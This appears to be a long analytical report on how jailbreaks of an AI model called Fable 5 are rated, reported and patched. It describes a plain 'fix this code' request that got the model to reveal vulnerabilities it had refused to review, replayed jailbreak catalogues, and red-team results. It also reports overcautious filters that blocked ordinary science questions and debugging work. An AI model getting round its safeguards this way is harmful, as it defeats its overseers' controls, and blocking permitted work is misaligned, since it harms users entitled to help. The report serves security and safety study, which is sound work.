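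| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

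Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills, though they can look alike. Capability gain measures whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with AI models a person needs to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter weeks to operate, but produces work that impresses professional hackers, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

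The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the finding is Informational, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples at the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes straight from ordinary tutorials.

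Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think the scoring understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced one especially dangerous result, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak that has not been fixed.

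### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which a vast number of Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written piece of text. The flaw became public in December 2021 and set off an emergency across the industry.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker could have entered a huge number of servers that no defender knew to protect. If the jailbreak worked only for that one vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But an assessor could then raise the level, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find, critical flaw in widely used software as its example of an output serious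 enough to justify doing so.

Suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today and the model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding drops to CJS-0.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

Three of the four axes are fairly easy to score roughly for "fix this code". The technique worked on a number of vulnerabilities, so its breadth is above zero, but it mostly helped with one task, finding flaws. Ease of weaponisation is mixed, because a three-word request produced the patches but the test scripts took several manual steps. Discoverability is close to the maximum, because a programmer could come across the request in ordinary work, and anyone has been able to read about it in the press since 15 June.

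The severity then depends only on capability gain, the only axis that differs between the columns in this table. The levels are rough estimates based on Anthropic's published descriptions.

| Axis | No gain over other tools | Some gain | Finds flaws that no other model can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Low | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | Middling | Middling |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Middling to high | Middling to high |
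| Discoverability | Not scored | High | High |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-1 or CJS-2 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Anthropic's comparison supports a score in the left-hand column. If Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all find the same flaws, an attacker gains nothing by using Fable 5 to find them. That score is the most reasonable one for what the researchers obtained, but it depends on two judgements that an assessor could make differently.

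One question is whether another AI model's ability to do the same reduces the gain to zero or only makes it small. In its June outline of the scale, Anthropic said that the score would be "low" if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, could do the same. In the Log4Shell example, the score is zero. Amazon's catalogued flaws resemble Log4Shell, since scanners already list many such flaws. The planted flaws are less clear-cut, because no scanner could have listed them. An assessor who gave them even the lowest score above zero would also have to count the other three axes, and the high score for discoverability could then raise the finding past Low, so a small difference of opinion could change the rating a lot.

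The other judgement is whether to measure capability gain by the flaws that the researchers found or by those that the same request would reveal in harder code. If "fix this code" would also have led Fable 5 to subtle vulnerabilities in mature software, the right-hand column applies, and the finding was nearly as serious as the administration feared. The published evidence can't rule this out. The officials who ordered the controls seem to have judged the technique by the flaws it might expose, while Anthropic considered only those it had already exposed.

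One of Moussouris's arguments could even raise the rating. In her post for Luta Security, she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She meant this as a reason not to try, but under Anthropic's rules the lack of a quick fix is a reason to move a jailbreak up a level. It is unclear whether an assessor can do this after scoring capability gain at zero, because Anthropic says both that the scoring stops at zero and that any calculated level can go up.

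### Objections to the scale

Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the comparison, announced the result and helped write the scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers in general have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models survive testing. Both have reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and in their experience the companies listen but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.

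They still support the draft scale, partly because a published standard at least lets an outside expert check a rating. The rule against lowering a level also seems to help, but it applies only after the scoring, so a developer that wants a low rating can give zero for capability gain at the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. Overruling that expert would need approval from the company's leadership, and the company would publish how often it happened.

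CNAS would give the job to the government instead. Its proposal, published while Fable 5 was still offline, would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test them on other companies' models and then judge the severity. CNAS also uses four axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people can obtain the technique, and whether it works only for single questions or also in long tasks the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for the last of these, though it matters a great deal for hacking. Government assessors would have less reason to protect a company's reputation, but after the events of June, Anthropic might not regard them as neutral either.

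A third possibility is an industry body. The newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, warns that a scale will have trouble winning trust if the companies it rates own it. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and the NSA.

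Because the baseline moves as more models learn to find subtle flaws, a jailbreak rated Critical today could be rated Informational next year, even though an attacker might be able to do just as much damage with it. Two companies could also each call their own jailbreak harmless because the other's model does the same thing, and neither would have to fix it.

The reply is that a rating should reflect what a fix would achieve. If Fable 5 stopped finding a certain kind of flaw, an attacker would switch to Kimi K2.7 within minutes, and programmers who use Fable 5 to repair their software would lose out. This argument is convincing when the alternative is a model that nobody can withdraw, but weaker when it is another American company's product, since that company could tighten its safeguards too. An assessor could reasonably give the two kinds of alternative different weight, but the draft treats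 all "publicly deployed resources" alike.

A narrow finding may also be an early sign of a wider one. CNAS points to Fable 5's record before launch, when Britain's AI Security Institute took hours to find a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges and days to extend it to long tasks. A rating given on the first day would have missed that extension, which was most of what mattered. This objection comes closest to the government's reasoning about Amazon's report, and the draft answers it only in part. Assessors can raise a level if a jailbreak combines with other known ones, but the scoring doesn't require them to find out how far a new technique extends. CNAS's plan to reproduce each attack and test its variants would show this, and would also have been the quickest way to settle the argument over "fix this code".

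Even a fair and up-to-date score would not reflect where the model is used. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can operate a company's live systems. The same technique is far more dangerous in the second case but gets the same score. CVSS scores for software flaws have the same problem, since they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to decide what federal agencies must fix and now uses a method that takes such facts into account.

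### Where the scale stands

In late November 2026, almost five months after publishing the scale, Anthropic still described it as an early draft and was asking for comments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have urged other developers to join the work and extend it beyond hacking to other catastrophic risks. OWASP's system, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data, was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber wrote about it. The newsletter mainly warns that each laboratory and regulator may settle on its own scale, as happened with software flaws before CVSS.

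## How jailbreaks are found and reported

A developer can rate only the jailbreaks it knows about. Anthropic learns of them from its own staff, government institutes, outsiders it pays, partner companies, people who post claims online, and its records of what customers do. The "fix this code" finding came from Amazon, a partner company, after others had spent thousands of hours attacking the same safeguards.

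### Testing before release

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A developer's own red-teamers, who attack the system with permission, can run many automated attacks and use the results to retrain the classifiers. This works well for finding variations on known attacks, but these testers work alongside the people who wrote the rules and may miss the same problems.

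Government testers see models from several companies, so they can try a method that worked on one model against another. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Contracted firms can spend days on a single realistic task, such as building a working exploit. Bounty programmes pay outsiders for jailbreaks and attract people with a wide range of skills and habits, although the prize rules largely determine what they look for.

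Anthropic reported in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that an external bounty for Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Three days later, Anthropic said that the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total without finding one.

Hours are a crude measure of testing, because one expert with good tools may achieve more in a day than a hundred hobbyists in a month. The British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". Its jailbreak worked on long tasks within days, but Anthropic didn't explain in the launch post why it wasn't universal. The method may have covered too few kinds of request, or needed reworking for each new one. The institute's short test is probably a better guide to what a well-funded attacker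 could do than the 1,000 hours of bounty work.

### Replaying old attacks and watching real use

Some testers keep a catalogue of known jailbreaks and replay it on each new model. The security firm 0DIN reports in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that 130 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown ended the Fable 5 test early, so 11 is a minimum. An outside partner of Anthropic's found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The two results may not conflict, because 0DIN counted jailbreaks without rating how harmful the answers were. Replaying a catalogue is a quick way to check whether a developer has closed old gaps, but it can't find new ones.

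Customers send requests that no tester has thought of, which is one reason Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic can reveal attacks that testing missed. The retention policy overrode earlier contracts that promised business customers zero retention, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at these records, deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases, and doesn't train models on them.

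Once someone reports a technique, the developer can also search the records to check whether anybody else has used it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, so the records still covered that whole period. Such a search works well for a technique with a distinctive form, but a search for "fix this code" would return a huge number of requests from ordinary programmers.

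### Whether the result held

On 30 June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In its September system card, Anthropic made the narrower claim that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of such a jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to develop might not meet that description, so the September statement doesn't confirm that Fable 5 was still free of universal jailbreaks. A new round of tests did find none in Fable 5.1.

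| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty participants | Fable 5 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Brief initial window | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon |
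| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | 24 code files and 200 questions | Flaws found in code but no working exploit; useful answers to 2 questions |

These results depend heavily on what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that in one, the model had identified and patched a vulnerability, which the company's policy now permits. It decided that the other ten also consisted of permitted requests. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do as well without Fable 5.1, but gives no test results to support this. If it is wrong, those four sessions are more serious than its classification suggests.

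The closest published counterpart to Amazon's test is one by Gray Swan, a security company. It gave its automated attacker 24 scenarios, each with a single code file that contained a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. In June, Anthropic had treated a similar result as a bypass and trained a classifier to stop it. By September, its policy allowed the same behaviour, so the testers had no bypass to report.

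### Why testing left the repair request unresolved

Amazon's researchers used a simple method to get Fable 5 to repair code it had refused to review. Anthropic has not explained why earlier testing left this gap, but its published accounts of the testing suggest possible reasons.

Bounty participants may have ignored the request because it would have earned them nothing. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier programme for weapons questions, which offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks. Anthropic judged the Fable 5 bounty by the same standard, at least in its launch post. A participant who noticed an ordinary repair request getting past the filter would have had a narrow finding and perhaps no prize. This explanation is less convincing for government institutes and contracted firms, which presumably weren't competing for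 prizes. Some narrow findings also reached Anthropic, which on 12 June described the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it as either entirely harmless or minor.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have known that Fable 5 would repair vulnerable code and decided to accept it. The list that Anthropic published in July includes debugging and the repair of simple or known flaws among the uses it never meant to block. Anthropic went further on 24 July, when it released Opus 5 with the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that every user could search source code for vulnerabilities, according to the model's system card. But a dated record of a decision to accept the behaviour before launch would have been useful in June, and Anthropic mentioned none in either of its public statements that month. It also trained a classifier to block the behaviour, though perhaps mainly to satisfy the government.

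Or everyone may have missed it because of how they scored the tests. Anthropic's automated attacker, for instance, works towards a definite goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether it has succeeded. That program would count a repaired file as a failed attack, while a test of harmless coding requests would count it as a success because the model had helped a programmer. Neither score would show that the repair contained information the model had just refused to give.

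The scoring explanation seems the most plausible, partly because scoring would affect every group of testers, regardless of skill or pay. It is also compatible with the other explanations, since a company that considers repairs harmless has little reason to score them otherwise. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing the bounty's terms and the findings it rejected.

Testers could look for this kind of gap directly with fairly little effort. They could take files on which the model refuses a security review, give it ordinary programming tasks on the same files, and compare the information in the answers. This would measure what a reader learns, regardless of how the request was labeled.

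### The claims made at launch

Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of supposedly dangerous answers as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the answers covered subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic examined them and said that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

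Pliny also published an alleged copy of Fable 5's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. VPNCentral reported that Anthropic had not confirmed it was genuine. Even a genuine copy would be little evidence about the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself and doesn't count extracting one as a cyber jailbreak.

Anthropic's denial spread less widely than the claim. Schneier (2026), one of the best-known commentators on computer security, stated as fact in the post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". 0DIN went further and named Pliny's post, not Amazon's report, as the immediate cause of the government's order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in rejecting the claim, and outsiders can't see the records it relied on. But a screenshot is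 poor evidence for the claim, because anyone can edit one or label another model's answer as Fable 5's.

### How to check a claim

An assessor first needs to establish which model wrote the answer. This can be hard with Fable 5, because the answer may have come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and a cropped screenshot can leave out the notice of the switch. If Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, Fable 5's filter worked, and the finding is about Opus 4.8. A good report therefore includes the complete exchange, the time, the product or programming interface used, and any notice or model name that came with the answer. The developer can then check the report against its own records, if it still has them.

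VPNCentral notes that Anthropic advises developers to handle refusals as normal successful responses, not as errors. An automated test that counts every successful response as an answer would therefore record each refusal as a jailbreak. For its own launch evaluations, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests, so that none of the answers could come from Opus 4.8.

For the first two days, one of Fable 5's safeguards operated without telling the user. In a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI models, the system could alter the request or adjust the model's internal workings, as thezvi explains. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback and amended the system card on 11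 June. The episode didn't concern requests to fix security flaws, but it shows why testers need visible safeguards. Someone who received a poor answer during those two days could not know whether the model lacked the skill or the system had interfered.

Once the assessor knows that Fable 5 wrote the answer, they have to decide whether the answer would help an attacker. A confident technical answer can be wrong, so someone has to run the code in an isolated environment and see what it does. The assessor should also repeat the request in new conversations, search for the same information in public sources and give the task to weaker models. Automatic tests can be fooled too, so Anthropic's attack tests use a separate grader to catch cases where the attacker satisfied the test without really completing the task. The company moved that grader to a newer model for the September round.

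### Who hears first

Software security has an established custom for such findings, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows it a fixed time, commonly 90 days, to prepare a patch before publishing the details. The deadline makes it hard for the maker to ignore the report, and publication gives users a reason to install the patch. The researcher normally doesn't need to tell a government about an ordinary flaw before the maker has had a chance to fix it. In its July post, Anthropic endorses this tradition and quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure is nearly always "clearly in the national interest".

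The custom only partly fits jailbreaks. Developers can change the safeguards on a hosted model for every user at once, so users don't have to read about the flaw and install a fix, which weakens one of the main reasons to publish. But a technique that works on one company's model may work on others, and those companies can't protect themselves if the researcher tells only the first. Anthropic observes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A 90-day deadline makes sense if a reliable fix exists, but a classifier may still miss some versions of the technique after retraining.

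Keeping a jailbreak secret is also less useful when the technique is an everyday request that programmers type all the time without knowing it is a jailbreak.

The June order came three days after the launch, so Anthropic had far less time than a software company would expect. The government had some reason to hurry because the model was already public, but such a short period leaves little time to reproduce a finding before deciding how to respond.

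Under the CNAS proposal, the government assessors who rate jailbreaks would also receive new reports, share information across the government and decide when it was safe to publish. They would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Officials could then compare a new report with recent ones, which they apparently had no regular way of doing in June. But a researcher might have to wait for a government's permission to publish. Software disclosure has a deadline partly so that no single party can suppress a finding.

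### The channels Anthropic opened after June

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports from outside security researchers. Researchers can submit any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. The announcements don't limit the programme to universal jailbreaks, so a finding like Amazon's could be reported there. Neither announcement mentions a reward, so researchers who depend on bounties for income may prefer to look for flaws elsewhere.

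Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. As described, the team would read submitted reports rather than monitor customers' traffic. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, the company promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It set no deadline in days for less severe jailbreaks.

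Anthropic has committed to giving government officials pre-release access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff will help officials test both. After release, the company will quickly investigate and triage significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials about them, and let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also give officials its threat reports before publication and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which an executive order of 2 June established.

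Anthropic's promise to notify officials covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and its announcement doesn't define the word. The company regarded Amazon's finding as minor, so under a strict reading it could receive the same report again, decide that it was insignificant and tell nobody. Officials would then hear about it from someone else, as they did in June. Requiring Anthropic to pass on every confirmed bypass, with its own rating attached, would avoid this, but it would also send the government many trivial reports.

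Few results from the new channels are available. Anthropic's September account of its safeguards testing covers the company's own automated attacks and the work of Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, but includes no figures from HackerOne. It is unclear how many reports the HackerOne programme has received, or whether any concerned ordinary coding requests.

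## How a jailbreak is patched and what the patch costs

A developer can often patch a confirmed jailbreak without changing the model, by retraining the classifier on examples of the technique and switching every user to the new version at once. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. The new classifier stopped nearly all uses of the reported technique but also flagged ordinary programming more often, and Anthropic spent the following months loosening its filters.

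### Retraining a classifier

Engineers first have to reproduce the jailbreak. They run the reported request many times, with the product and settings the reporter used, to see how often it works and which safeguard failed to block it. Then they need many more examples than the report contains, because a classifier trained on one prompt may learn to recognise only that prompt.

A language model can write the extra training examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied six known types of jailbreak, assuming that the developer had seen as few as one successful attempt at each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each type that kept the original's style but made a different harmful request. The team further trained an existing classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

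After retraining on one real example of each type of attack, the classifier cut the success rate of further attempts by an average of 99.6%. The team also tested altered versions of each type, because attackers adapt once a developer blocks them. The classifier cut the success rate of these by 93.6%, so they kept about 16 times as much of their original success rate as the familiar attacks did. A simpler defence, which searched prompts for text patterns typical of the known attacks, did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on altered ones.

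Developers still use the basic method, although that classifier read only the request and the models it guarded are now old. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, changed them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and repeatedly added attacks written by its automated red-teamers.

The training data also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack. If every example containing the word "fix" is an attack, the classifier will learn to block the word. Harmless examples are fairly easy to write when the jailbreak has an odd form, as most of those in the 2024 study did. For "fix this code", the harmless example may be the same three words with a different file attached. The classifier then has to determine from the file and the patch whether a missing length check is a security flaw or only a bug that crashes the program.

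Before deployment, engineers measure how often the new classifier misses the technique and how often it blocks harmless requests. Peng and colleagues set their classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, then checked it on WildChat, a public collection of people's requests to ChatGPT. Refusals rose only slightly, which the team acknowledged was partly because they had also trained the classifier on WildChat requests.

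General conversation is a poor test for a patch that affects programmers. Suppose debugging makes up 2% of the test requests and the new classifier blocks an extra 20% of the debugging requests. The overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, which looks tolerable, but people who debug all day have an extra 20% of their requests blocked.

Small samples can also hide a filter's mistakes. To be 95% confident that a filter blocks at least 99% of jailbreak attempts, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts with no misses. Showing with the same confidence that it blocks fewer than one harmless request in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

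A developer can also run a new classifier on live traffic before letting it block anything. This was difficult in June because Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic still had records from the three days after launch and traffic on its Opus models, but Opus users may not have been asking for the same things as Fable 5 users.

### The June patch

Anthropic trained the new classifier while it was negotiating with the government. It says the classifier stops more than 99% of attempts to use the technique described in Amazon's report. Attempts that get through may still yield some information, but Anthropic considers it too limited to help an attacker. The company has not published how many attempts it tested or the range of files and wordings it used.

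Anthropic says the researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who tested the safeguards thought equally highly of the versions before and after the change. That is reassuring about the safeguards in general, but it is not evidence that the patch improved them. Anthropic gives no results from the centre's tests.

The 99% figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other code-editing requests whose answers can expose a flaw, such as requests to translate or restructure a program. The 2024 experiment suggests that the classifier would do worse on these, though it can't show by how much. A classifier that reads the answer may handle new wordings better than one that reads only the request, because the patch looks much the same however the user asks for it.

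The patch's protection is further limited because Opus 4.8 normally answers the blocked requests, and it could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the patch protects only against flaws that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not. Nobody has publicly linked such a flaw to the technique.

### What a 1% failure rate means

If a filter blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 63% for 100 attempts. If the filter blocks 99.9%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%.

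| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if the filter blocks 99% | If it blocks 99.9% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who resends the same request and file gives the classifier almost the same text, so the result will usually be the same. The text differs mainly in the model's answer, which can vary a little each time.

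Suppose the classifier catches 99% of files and misses the same 1% every time. An attacker who submits one file 100 times still has a 1% chance of success, but one who submits 100 different files has a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

Attackers can also learn from a notice that the filter has blocked a request. They then know that the wording failed, so their next attempt may have a better chance. But repeated blocks leave a record, and Anthropic may close the account before the attacker finds a wording that works.

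A single successful jailbreak may gain an attacker very little, because it yields a patch for only one file, and that patch may be wrong or may fix a flaw that no outsider can reach. To build an exploit from the patch, the attacker has to keep working on the same target, which gives the classifiers more activity to detect.

A low success rate per file offers less protection against an attacker who would be satisfied with any flaw in any of thousands of programs, because that person can keep submitting new files until one gets through. The developer therefore depends more on noticing the unusual volume of requests.

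### What the filters cost programmers

Users complained about Fable 5's filters well before the patch. In launch week, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called them almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

Much of the early trouble involved science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected reports from several independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, reported that the model refused about 35% of them and that its safeguards had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

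Repairing insecure code seems to have caused much less trouble at launch. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no safety refusals. This fits Amazon's finding that the original filter allowed repairs. It also suggests that blocks on this kind of work after the model's return were largely new.

Mercor, which tests AI models on professional work, gives a before-and-after comparison in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, using the same two benchmarks in June and July. One of them, APEX-SWE, is half integration (building and connecting systems) and half observability (diagnosing faults from the kind of records that running software produces). The scores are the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

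| Test | June launch | July return |
|---|---:|---:|
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| APEX-SWE, building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, diagnosing faults | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents, professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was in debugging. The model's performance on office tasks hardly changed. On APEX-SWE, it still scored higher than Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a margin of error of ±6.2 points for the overall June score. If the July score has a similar margin and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about ±8.8 points. The 10.7-point fall is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

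Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier but doesn't explain how it scored blocked tasks. In June, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 26 points at diagnosing faults. If Opus 4.8 answered the blocked tasks in July and did about as well as before, the classifier would have had to divert around three-quarters of the fault-diagnosis tasks to cause a 19-point fall. If Mercor counted each block as a failure, blocking about 28% of them would have been enough, which is still a lot for ordinary debugging.

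BridgeMind reported a far larger fall, from 86.2 to 25.9 on a debugging test. If blocked tasks scored zero, the classifier would have had to block about 70% of the tasks to cause that drop. If Opus 4.8 answered the blocked tasks instead, it would have had to do very badly on them, which seems unlikely for a model that programmers use every day. Blocked tasks therefore explain the drop better than worse answers do.

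A change in the scoring rule can cause this kind of fall even when the model and the filter stay the same. Before the withdrawal, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18%, the second-best of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. It was 55.56%, in 94th place, when refusals counted as failures.

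Both rules match what some users experience. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, Opus 4.8 automatically answers a blocked request, so a programmer loses only the difference in performance between the two models. Companies that build Fable 5 into their own software through Anthropic's API get a refusal instead of an answer unless they have turned on the fallback. For companies without the fallback, a score that counts blocks as failures is more accurate.

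Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but the reaction is unsurprising from people whose coding assistant keeps changing in the middle of a job.

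### Whether the behaviour could be fixed

Moussouris wrote in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic's patch stopped the behaviour, at least in the form Amazon reported, but it also weakened the model for defenders, as she had predicted. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the new classifier.

She wrote about this again in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argues that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, so a filter that flags more of both slows down the people it should help, while attackers keep using foreign and open-weight models. She relies on Anthropic's admission and presents no measurements of her own. Mercor's results fit her argument, since most of the losses were in debugging.

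She also compares the filters to the American export controls of the 1990s, which led browsers and websites to use weak encryption that attackers could easily break. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Weak encryption exposed everyone who used those browsers and websites, usually without their knowledge, whereas a programmer is told when Fable 5 blocks a request, gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, and can try another company's model.

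Anthropic's later decisions support Moussouris more strongly than the patch does. Less than four weeks after announcing the patch, Anthropic began letting every user search source code for flaws, first with Opus 5 and later with Fable 5.1. If users are allowed to search for flaws, there is little reason to block a repair for revealing what they would find. Anthropic never showed that a classifier could separate dangerous repairs from innocent ones without unacceptable drawbacks, and within months it had stopped using classifiers to make that distinction for source code.

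A filter doesn't have to burden defenders as heavily as the June patch did. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but still blocks exploit writing. Moussouris objects to the guardrails most likely to get in defenders' way or drive up computing costs, but she doesn't want to remove every guardrail.

### Later updates to the filters

The biology filter, which had been very broad at launch, was the first that Anthropic loosened on Fable 5 itself. Over several weeks in the summer, Anthropic rewrote the filter's list of allowed and blocked content in much more detail, with advice from inside and outside the company. It then used the list to produce new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

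After the resulting update of 7 August, users could expect help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists. The biology team had time to describe the harmless requests carefully, whereas the June patch, which added a new target to the cybersecurity filter, was made under great time pressure.

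The cybersecurity filters changed with new models.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Opus 5 | About 85% fewer interventions expected than with Fable 5 |
| 7 August | Fable 5, biology update | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

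The figure for Opus 5 comes from SecurityWeek, and the one for Fable 5.2 comes from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The last two cybersecurity cuts probably don't apply to the same users and requests, since one is measured in interventions per session for some users and the other in blocked requests in early tests. If they did, Fable 5.2 would block only about 18% as much as Fable 5.

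The reductions for Fable 5.1 came partly from the policy change. As a safety margin, a developer also blocks harmless work that is close to what it forbids. Once Anthropic allowed users to look for flaws in source code, it no longer needed that margin around the search for flaws. Anthropic says the revised policy let it reduce false positives on secure coding, patching known vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

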